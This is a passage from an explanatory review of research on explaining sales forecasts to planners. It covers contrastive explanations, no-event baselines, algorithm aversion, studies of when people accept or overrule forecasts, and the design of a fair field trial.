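The last row gives ranges because the paper is inconsistent about which system each figure for full explanations belongs to. Contrastive explanations produced significantly more trust than full ones for both systems, but neither kind produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who read a full explanation were significantly less likely than people who read none to believe that the system had acted correctly.

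Winikoff suspects that long or complex explanations reduce confidence. If so, a manager who receives a list of twenty drivers might doubt a good forecast. Winikoff describes the systems in this experiment as trustworthy, so more confidence was appropriate, but an explanation that caused some doubt could be useful with a system that often made mistakes.

People preferred the shorter, contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the remaining two. The choice of foil may explain one of the preferences for the full explanation. The contrastive explanation covered why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula instead of throwing it, but left out that the pancake was ready to flip. People would have needed that fact if they were wondering why the robot flipped it at all. Winikoff recommends letting users state the foil themselves.

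### What these foils have in common with a no-event baseline

A no-event baseline is another forecast from the same model, and it may or may not be what the manager had in mind. The experiments used other kinds of foil. Buçinca and colleagues compared a recommendation with what a person would probably choose, and Winikoff compared an action with another the agent could have taken.

Suppose the manager expects to sell 150 crates in a promotion week because the last promotion sold that many, while the model forecasts 140. An explanation of the kind Buçinca and colleagues tested might read, "The forecast is 140 rather than 150 because this week's discount is smaller than last time." Comparing the forecast with the baseline of 100 would not explain the 10-crate difference, because the manager has already accounted for the promotion.

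If the manager knows that head office has cancelled the promotion, however, their expectation matches the baseline, and the comparison shows what is wrong with the forecast. A no-event baseline is therefore most useful when the manager disagrees with the forecast about whether an event will happen, and less useful when the disagreement is about how much will sell during it. Software could show both comparisons if it had the manager's estimate.

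*Why Someone Asked 'Why'* (Besch and Gerstenberg, 2026) provides some evidence about which foil people have in mind when they do not state one. In the study, 200 people read short stories, such as one in which Sally opens a window in a hot room. One group decided what someone who asked "Why did Sally open the window?" had meant. The other groups judged what might happen next, which alternative was closest to what happened, or what could have happened instead.

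The last of these judgments correlated most strongly with the foil, at 0.82, compared with 0.62 for the closest alternative and 0.58 for what people expected beforehand. This result fits Kahneman and Miller's view of causes and gives some support to a baseline that removes the promotion but keeps the holiday. However, people chose from only three options, and none of the stories involved forecasts.

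Besch and Gerstenberg also gave the task to four language models. The best chose the same foil as most people in 12 of the 15 stories, and the worst in 5. This is another reason for software to state the baseline next to the number, so that the manager can correct a wrong guess.

These results apply only partly to sales forecasts. They support Tim Miller's point that an explanation should give only the differences from the foil, provided the reader has that foil in mind. They do not show that seeing a lift of 40 crates would improve a manager's orders. Ordering stock also differs from choosing an exercise because an order can be slightly wrong, and ordering 145 crates instead of 140 usually costs little.

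No published experiment appears to have compared explaining forecasts against a no-event baseline with explaining the same forecasts against another baseline. The closest study, *Forecasting from time series subject to sporadic perturbations* (De Baets and Harvey, 2018), did not test explanations. It asked people to forecast sales that promotions had disturbed. Their forecasts were too low for promotional periods and too high for normal ones. Statistical forecasts made people's answers less scattered but did not reduce either bias. The statistical forecasts helped equally whether or not the researchers had removed the effects of past promotions from the sales history.

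A forecast made after removing those effects is similar to a no-event baseline, so this result suggests that a baseline alone is not enough. People still have to add the promotion's effect themselves, and they tend to add too little. In a second experiment, De Baets and Harvey provided the best possible forecasts, which included the full effects of promotions. The biases almost disappeared and the random error fell by 20%. The shop's manager should therefore always see the total of 140 crates, with the baseline of 100 used to explain that total rather than as a starting point for the manager's own estimate.

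A direct test would give planners the same forecasts with different baselines, such as a week with nothing planned, the previous week and the yearly average, and compare their orders with actual sales. Some forecasts should include a promotion that head office has cancelled, because a no-event baseline should help most there. The test would need about 130 planners per baseline to have an 80% chance of detecting the best baseline's advantage, if that advantage were as large as the predicted foil's over the ordinary explanation in the exercise experiment.

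## Whether explanations make people act on forecasts

A good forecast helps a shop only if the manager acts on it. The fashion chain Zara tested a program that recommended price cuts for clearance sales, and managers who followed its advice raised clearance revenue by almost 6%, according to IESE Insight, a business school's magazine. After Zara introduced the program in its stores and franchises worldwide, managers began to ignore the recommendations, sometimes more than half the time. Few studies have tested explanations as a remedy on forecasting tasks, and their results are mixed.

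### Why people overrule forecasts

*Algorithm aversion* is a conscious or unconscious reluctance to accept a program's recommendations, according to MIT Sloan's *What is algorithmic aversion?* Seeing a program make mistakes seems to be an important cause. *Why Does My Model Fail?* (Lucic, Haned and de Rijke, 2020) cites experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people who saw a program make errors lost confidence in it and became more likely to choose a human forecaster, even if they had seen the program do better than the human.

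People do not necessarily distrust programs from the start. In the six experiments of *Algorithm appreciation*, lay people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from a program rather than a person, although they gave too little weight to advice in general.

McKinley, Brau and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Change How Demand Planners Adjust Forecasts?*, ran two laboratory experiments and analysed about 575,000 observations from a multinational retailer that was replacing a traditional forecasting model with an AI system. Managers usually lowered forecasts that were too high and raised ones that were too low, and they made smaller adjustments as the system improved. But they reacted more strongly to poor forecasts from AI than to equally poor ones from a traditional model. The laboratory experiments are important for this last finding because the retailer changed the model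 and its name together, so its data alone can't separate the two effects.

McKinley and colleagues think people expect more of AI and so are more disappointed when it fails. If so, a shop could prepare its managers by telling them how often the new model is likely to be wrong, and by how much.

Another remedy is to tell people how things turned out. In the experiment reported in *Will We Trust What We Don’t Understand?*, people made predictions with an AI system's help. Making the system easier to interpret led to no robust increase in trust, while feedback on outcomes had a larger and more reliable effect. The experimenters measured trust by behaviour, using the *weight of advice*:

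weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the shop's manager expects to sell 120 crates, sees a forecast of 140 and changes the estimate to 135, the weight is 15 ÷ 20, or 0.75. Ignoring the forecast gives 0 and adopting it gives 1. A higher weight is not always better. Knowledge at Wharton's account of the experiment describes a user who first gives an event a 25% chance, learns that the AI gives it 50%, and then says 75%, which is a weight of 2. Other participants stopped trusting the AI after a single failure.

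### Understanding a forecast and accepting it

Lucic and colleagues worked with Ahold Delhaize, a large Dutch retailer whose analysts used simple forecasting models and were considering more complex ones. Because people react badly to errors, the researchers designed a method for explaining the complex model's worst ones. The model predicted a store's monthly sales from 45 inputs, such as floor area, staff hours and advertising costs. An error counted as large if it was more than

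Q₃ + 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁)

where a quarter of all errors are below Q₁ and three-quarters are below Q₃. About 4% of the forecasts had errors this large.

For each large error, the method uses LIME to pick the inputs that mattered most (five in this study). It replaces one of these inputs with a random value from the usual range among well-predicted cases, runs the model again, and repeats this thousands of times for each input. It keeps the altered versions whose forecasts come reasonably close to the store's actual sales. The explanation gives a "reasonable range" for each input, its average among the kept versions plus or minus one standard deviation, and shows whether the forecast rises or falls as the input increases.

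In one example, a store had 9,628 contracted staff hours, above the reasonable range of 4,140 to 6,565. Its advertising costs, transactions, headcount and floor area were also above their ranges, so the model probably failed because the store was unusually large. This explanation is contrastive because it compares the failed forecast with one that has an ordinary error.

The method has limits as a guide to ordering. It requires the actual sales, so it can explain an error only afterwards. It also compares the forecast for an altered store with the real store's sales, although a store with half the floor area would presumably have sold less. Unusual inputs are also a weak warning of large errors. All five inputs were outside their ranges in 48% of the cases with large errors and in 24% of the others. Because large errors are rare, a forecast with all five inputs out of range would have only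 about an 8% chance of a large error.

The researchers tested the explanations on 75 people from Ahold Delhaize and the University of Amsterdam, including data scientists, personnel strategists and senior executives. Forty-four saw explanations and answered three test questions, getting 81.1% of the answers right. The other 31 saw no explanations and did not answer these questions. Two questions asked whether a forecast would have a large error, and 84.1% of people got each one right. The third asked how the inputs would have to change to avoid the error, and 75.0% got it right. People could answer by checking whether the inputs were inside their ranges, so the score mainly measures whether they could read the table.

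People who saw the explanations agreed more strongly that they understood why the model made large errors, but they did not trust the model significantly more or show more support for using it. This may have been sensible, since learning why a model fails is not a reason to think it fails less often.

The comparison between the groups is also fairly weak. Instead of assigning people at random, Lucic and colleagues first recruited everyone who would see explanations, then recruited the other group. With so few participants, they could easily have missed a moderate change in trust. Because nobody had to place an order, the study can't show whether understanding the errors would have helped people use the forecasts better.

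Feddersen's experiment recorded what people did with forecasts. Each participant managed three food products and could adjust Prophet's 14-day sales forecasts. One group saw only the forecasts. A second also saw the parts that Prophet adds together to make them, such as the weekly pattern, and a third could also redraw those parts.

| Screen | People | Forecasts left unchanged | Size of adjustments | Error compared with Prophet's | Satisfaction |
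|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast only | 75 | 14% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Parts shown | 77 | 22% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Parts shown and editable | 78 | 38% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

The size of adjustments is the total adjustment divided by the total needed to make the forecasts perfect. An error above 1 means the adjustments made the forecasts worse. All three groups therefore did worse on average than if they had left every forecast unchanged.

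Showing people the parts of a forecast reduced the size of their adjustments, but the differences in average error were not statistically significant. The error ratio varied least when people could see the parts but not edit them, with a standard deviation of 0.22, compared with 0.36 when they saw only the forecast and 0.44 when they could edit the parts. One change to a weekly pattern alters every forecast that uses it, so a bad edit could quickly make many forecasts worse. Four of the five largest adjustments came from the group that could edit the parts.

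People who saw only the forecasts, with no explanation of the model, were the most satisfied and rated their understanding of the model highest. Feddersen suggests that the more complicated screens made people realise what they did not understand. A retailer that chose its software by asking planners which screen they liked would probably choose the one with no explanation.

The experiment's design may explain some of these differences. Participants earned 20 cents for each percentage point by which they improved a forecast, up to a dollar per product, and lost nothing for making it worse. Those who left every forecast alone earned no bonus, even when that was the sensible choice. The forecast-only task was also the quickest and so paid the most per hour, which may have attracted experienced online workers who noticed that bad adjustments carried no penalty. Participants also had no information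 that Prophet lacked, whereas a planner may know about a cancelled promotion. Feddersen therefore calls the experiment a worst case. Even so, participants clearly improved one product's forecast, which was visibly too low.

DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022) ran a field experiment at a fashion company where employees decide how many of each product to send to each store. Brown's *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms* identifies the company as Tapestry, which owns Coach and Kate Spade. For half the decisions, employees received recommendations based on a weighted average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, the recommendations came from a machine-learning model that used 16 weeks of data along with promotions and holidays.

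Employees could not follow how the machine-learning model worked, but they accepted more of its recommendations than the simple model's. When the two models were about equally good, overruling the simple one led to more empty shelves, fewer sales and less revenue.

To find out why, DeStefano and colleagues held 31 interviews with 14 employees. When the simple model recommended something surprising, employees tried to work out why, made up a story about how the sales figures had produced the recommendation, and overruled it. The researchers call this *overconfident troubleshooting*. Employees could not do this with the machine-learning model, and they knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test it.

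However, this did not test explanations, because the models differed in their data and developers as well as in how easy they were to understand. An employee who knew that a three-week average does not account for next week's holiday also had good reason to overrule it. A cleaner experiment would use one model and explain only half of its recommendations.

Overconfident troubleshooting is still a risk with a no-event baseline, because the manager can dispute both the baseline and the event's effect instead of a single forecast. Suppose the forecast is 140 crates, including 40 added by a promotion, and the manager remembers an earlier promotion that seemed to add 60. If the earlier promotion ran during a heatwave, raising the order to 160 would probably be a mistake. Without the explanation, the manager might have accepted 140.

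### What acceptance is worth

It is tempting to judge an explanation by how many forecasts people accept. A simple calculation shows why this can be misleading. Suppose that 80 out of 100 forecasts are better than the planner's own estimate, and accepting one of these gains 1 unit of money. The other 20 are worse, and accepting one loses 5. Rejecting a forecast gains and loses nothing, because the planner then orders what they would have ordered anyway. If the planner accepts a share *a* of the better forecasts and a share *b* of the worse ones, the total gain is

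80 × 1 × *a* − 20 × 5 × *b* = 80*a* − 100*b*

| | Better forecasts accepted | Worse forecasts accepted | All forecasts accepted | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| No explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% | −12 |
| Explanation A | 75% | 75% | 75% | −15 |
| Explanation B | 70% | 30% | 62% | 26 |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | −20 |

A supplier that measured only acceptance would choose explanation A, which raises acceptance by 15 percentage points but makes the planner worse off. Explanation B raises acceptance by only 2 points, which a small study would probably miss, but it turns a loss of 12 into a gain of 26, mostly by helping the planner reject bad forecasts.

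The result depends on how much the planner loses by accepting a bad forecast. If the loss were 2 units instead of 5, the gains would be 24 without an explanation, 30 with A and 44 with B. Explanation A would then be useful, although it still would not help the planner tell good forecasts from bad ones. An explanation that makes people accept more forecasts, good and bad alike, helps when the loss is below 4 units, because the average forecast is then worth accepting, and does harm when the loss is above 4.

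People in the exercise experiment accepted about 73% of the program's correct recommendations and nearly 60% of its wrong ones. With a loss of 5, they would roughly break even. For an aid agency, the loss from relying on a forecast that misses a crisis could be far larger.

A shop can estimate these figures from its records if planners write down their own estimates before they see the forecasts. For each past week, an analyst calculates what the shop would have earned by ordering from the model's forecast, then subtracts what it would have earned by ordering from the planner's estimate. The result is the gain or loss from accepting that forecast. Few shops will have such records, because planners can't easily say what they would have ordered once they have seen the forecast.

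### Results across many studies

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between the explainability of AI systems and people's trust in them. Explanation A would also produce such a correlation, so the finding is not evidence that explanations improve decisions. Haag, Hopf and Staake (2026), in *Validating Explainer Methods*, are more optimistic and cite earlier studies in which explanations improved decisions, trust or the acceptance of advice. As the calculation shows, trust and acceptance can increase while decisions get worse.

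*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) measured performance instead. Its software finds new experiments on people working with AI, extracts the results and updates the averages. In October 2026 it covered 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI did 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone. But in the 171 results that also included AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. A person who helps a good AI system often makes its results worse, as the participants in Feddersen's experiment did with Prophet.

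People improved more over working alone when the AI gave an explanation (p = 0.002). This is probably the best evidence for explanations from a large collection of studies. It has limited bearing on sales forecasts, though, because Vaccaro and colleagues included only generative AI, such as chatbots, and left out simple predictive models. They also describe this part of the analysis as exploratory, because experiments with and without explanations may also differ in other ways.

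Comparing people who use the AI with people working alone also can't show whether one explanation is better than another. If the AI is usually better than the person, anything that makes people accept more of its advice will improve their results. Vaccaro and colleagues found the largest gains where the AI was stronger than the human.

A 2024 meta-analysis by the same three researchers found that explanations did not help people and AI together to beat the better of the two alone. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) went back to the meta-analysis's 74 studies and recorded whether participants were told the right answer after each case. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.31 standard deviations. When they had both explanations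 and feedback, it did better, by 0.30 standard deviations.

Berger and colleagues think that feedback lets people learn when the AI is reliable. This is plausible, but the second figure comes from only 24 results, and its interval, from −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. None of the studies tested feedback by giving it to only some participants, so another difference between the studies could be responsible.

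If they are right, a shop has an advantage over most laboratories, because it finds out every week how much it sold. But a manager who orders 140 crates and sells out knows only that customers wanted at least 140. The manager also can't tell from the sales whether the promotion added 40 crates. An aid agency that plans from a three-year forecast must wait three years to check it. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback makes learning harder.

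In one manufacturing task, the median error rate was five times lower among experts who saw explanations alongside an AI system's predictions than among experts who saw only the predictions (*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, 2024). The explanations were heatmaps, coloured pictures that mark what influenced a prediction.

One possible reason is that a heatmap shows the expert something they can check. A planner can't check next week's sales, but can ask head office whether the promotion is still on. An explanation that names a planned event is therefore more likely to help than one that attributes 40 crates to "recent sales patterns".

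### Helping people reject the right forecasts

More information can make it harder to notice a bad prediction. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with help from a model. In the first experiment, some people saw only the model's prediction, and others also saw the formula behind it. The formula used either two features of the apartment or eight. Everybody saw the same apartments and the same predictions.

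People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing what the model would predict. But they did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than people who saw no formula, although the model was more accurate than they were.

The last two apartments were odd because they had more bathrooms than bedrooms, and the model's predictions for them were much too high. People who could see the formula were less likely to correct these predictions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself. In a later experiment, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared when a message pointed out that the apartment was unusual. People with the formula also corrected mistakes better when they made their own estimate before seeing the model.

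This is another reason for the shop to put any warning above the explanation. Asking for the manager's own estimate first might also help, although it takes time and could make the manager reluctant to give up a poor guess.

Asking people for a reason can also prevent bad adjustments. Feddersen's review cites an experiment in which people had to request an adjustment explicitly or explain it. This reduced harmful adjustments and kept the useful ones. For example, a planner would have good reason to change the forecast if head office had cancelled the promotion, but not if 140 merely looked too high. McKinley and colleagues similarly advise planners to step in only when they know about a special event that isn't in the system, such as a strike at a supplier.

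In many companies, someone other than the planner decides whether to keep the planner's change to a forecast. In *Guiding supervisors in artificial intelligence-enabled forecasting*, Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Lee (2025) studied how supervisors choose between an AI system's demand forecast and a planner's revision of it. In the first experiment, supervisors learned how likely revisions were, overall, to improve the forecasts. Their choices showed signs of overoptimism and of sticking too closely to the average.

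The second experiment gave separate probabilities for upward and downward revisions, and for large and small ones. Khosrowabadi and colleagues found that making the differences between the probabilities more obvious had no significant effect when the amount of detail stayed the same. But when the differences were obvious, more detail led supervisors to use the guidance more.

Such guidance could be valuable because some kinds of adjustment are much better than others. In a British drug company that Feddersen's review describes, large downward adjustments improved the forecasts, while upward adjustments, especially small ones, made them worse on average. A supervisor there should probably approve a planner's cut from 140 crates to 90 more readily than a rise from 140 to 145. But statistics about past revisions explain the planner's record rather than the current forecast, so the supervisor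 would still need to ask why the planner wanted to cut it.

### A fair trial

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments are a good model for a trial of forecast explanations, because only the presentation differed between the groups that used a model. A shop chain could assign its planners at random to three groups, which would see

1. the sales history and the list of planned events, with no forecast
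2. the same information and the forecast
3. the same information, the forecast and an explanation that compares it with a no-event baseline.

The first group shows which forecasts are better than the planners' own estimates. The difference between the second and third groups is the effect of the explanation. A fourth group could see an explanation of a different week's forecast, to check whether an irrelevant explanation has the same effect.

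Assigning planners to receive forecasts with or without explanations is better than assigning individual orders, because planners remember what they learn. A planner who learns from Monday's explanation that the model accounts for holidays will still know it on Tuesday, even if Tuesday's forecast has no explanation.

The planners need to know the consequences of a mistake. *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) examined 46 studies of decisions made with AI. Thirty-nine concluded that people had decided badly, but only 10 of those had given participants enough information to work out the best decision. To do so, participants need to know the possible choices, how the experimenter will score those choices, and something about how often each outcome occurs.

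A shop's best order can differ from its sales forecast. Suppose each unsold crate costs the shop €1 and each crate it runs short costs €3 in lost profit. The shop should then order enough to meet demand in 3 ÷ (3 + 1), or 75%, of weeks. If the forecast is 140 crates and sales fall between 125 and 155 in 80% of such weeks, the best order is about 148, assuming a bell curve. In a study that counted only an order of 140 as acceptance, this good decision would count as distrust of the forecast. The trial should therefore ask for an estimate of sales as well as an order.

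Planners should gain and lose real money according to the cost of their orders. A bonus for improvements with no penalty for damage, as in Feddersen's experiment, encourages people to gamble. It is also fairer to judge an order by the information available at the time. In an example from Hullman and colleagues, someone who brings an umbrella because rain was forecast has not necessarily made a mistake if it stays dry.

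The trial must include some wrong forecasts, or it can't distinguish explanation A from explanation B. The errors should include some that a good explanation would reveal and some that it would not.

| Week | What the explanation would show |
|---|---|
| Head office has cancelled the promotion but the model still includes it | 40 crates for a promotion that will not happen |
| Somebody recorded last week's sales as 10 crates instead of 100 | A baseline that looks too low |
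| The promotion is in a cool week, but the model learned mostly from hot ones | Nothing unusual |
| The forecast is surprisingly high but right | A promotion and a holiday in the same week |

A useful explanation would make planners reject more forecasts in the first two kinds of week and accept more in the last. It can't be expected to help in the third, where the lift is too large for a reason the model has no information about. If planners reject more forecasts in all four, the explanation is only making them doubtful. An average over all the weeks would hide this.

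Wrong forecasts should be about as common in the trial as in real life. If half the forecasts were wrong, planners would learn to distrust a model that deserves more confidence. Planners in at least some groups should also see the actual sales after each decision. Comparing explanations with and without this feedback would test Berger and colleagues' idea directly.

Planting errors in real orders would be wasteful, so this part of the trial should use past weeks with the sales hidden. The chain can then calculate what each order would have earned. It has to leave out weeks when the shop sold out, including some of the busiest. A second stage can cover those weeks by showing explanations to a random half of the planners in their ordinary work. The chain would measure wasted stock, empty shelves, profit and the time planners spend on each order.

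The trial also needs a lot of planners. Suppose that planners without an explanation accept 60% of the wrong forecasts, and the chain wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 50%. That would take about 390 decisions about wrong forecasts in each group if every decision were independent. But a trusting planner will tend to accept many wrong forecasts and a sceptical one few. If each planner sees 10 wrong forecasts, and two decisions by the same planner have a correlation of 0.1, the number rises by a factor of

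1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9

Each group then needs about 74 planners. If one forecast in five is wrong, each planner has to make 50 decisions. Detecting a fall to 30%, as with explanation B, would in theory take only about eight planners per group, but the result would depend heavily on which people took part.
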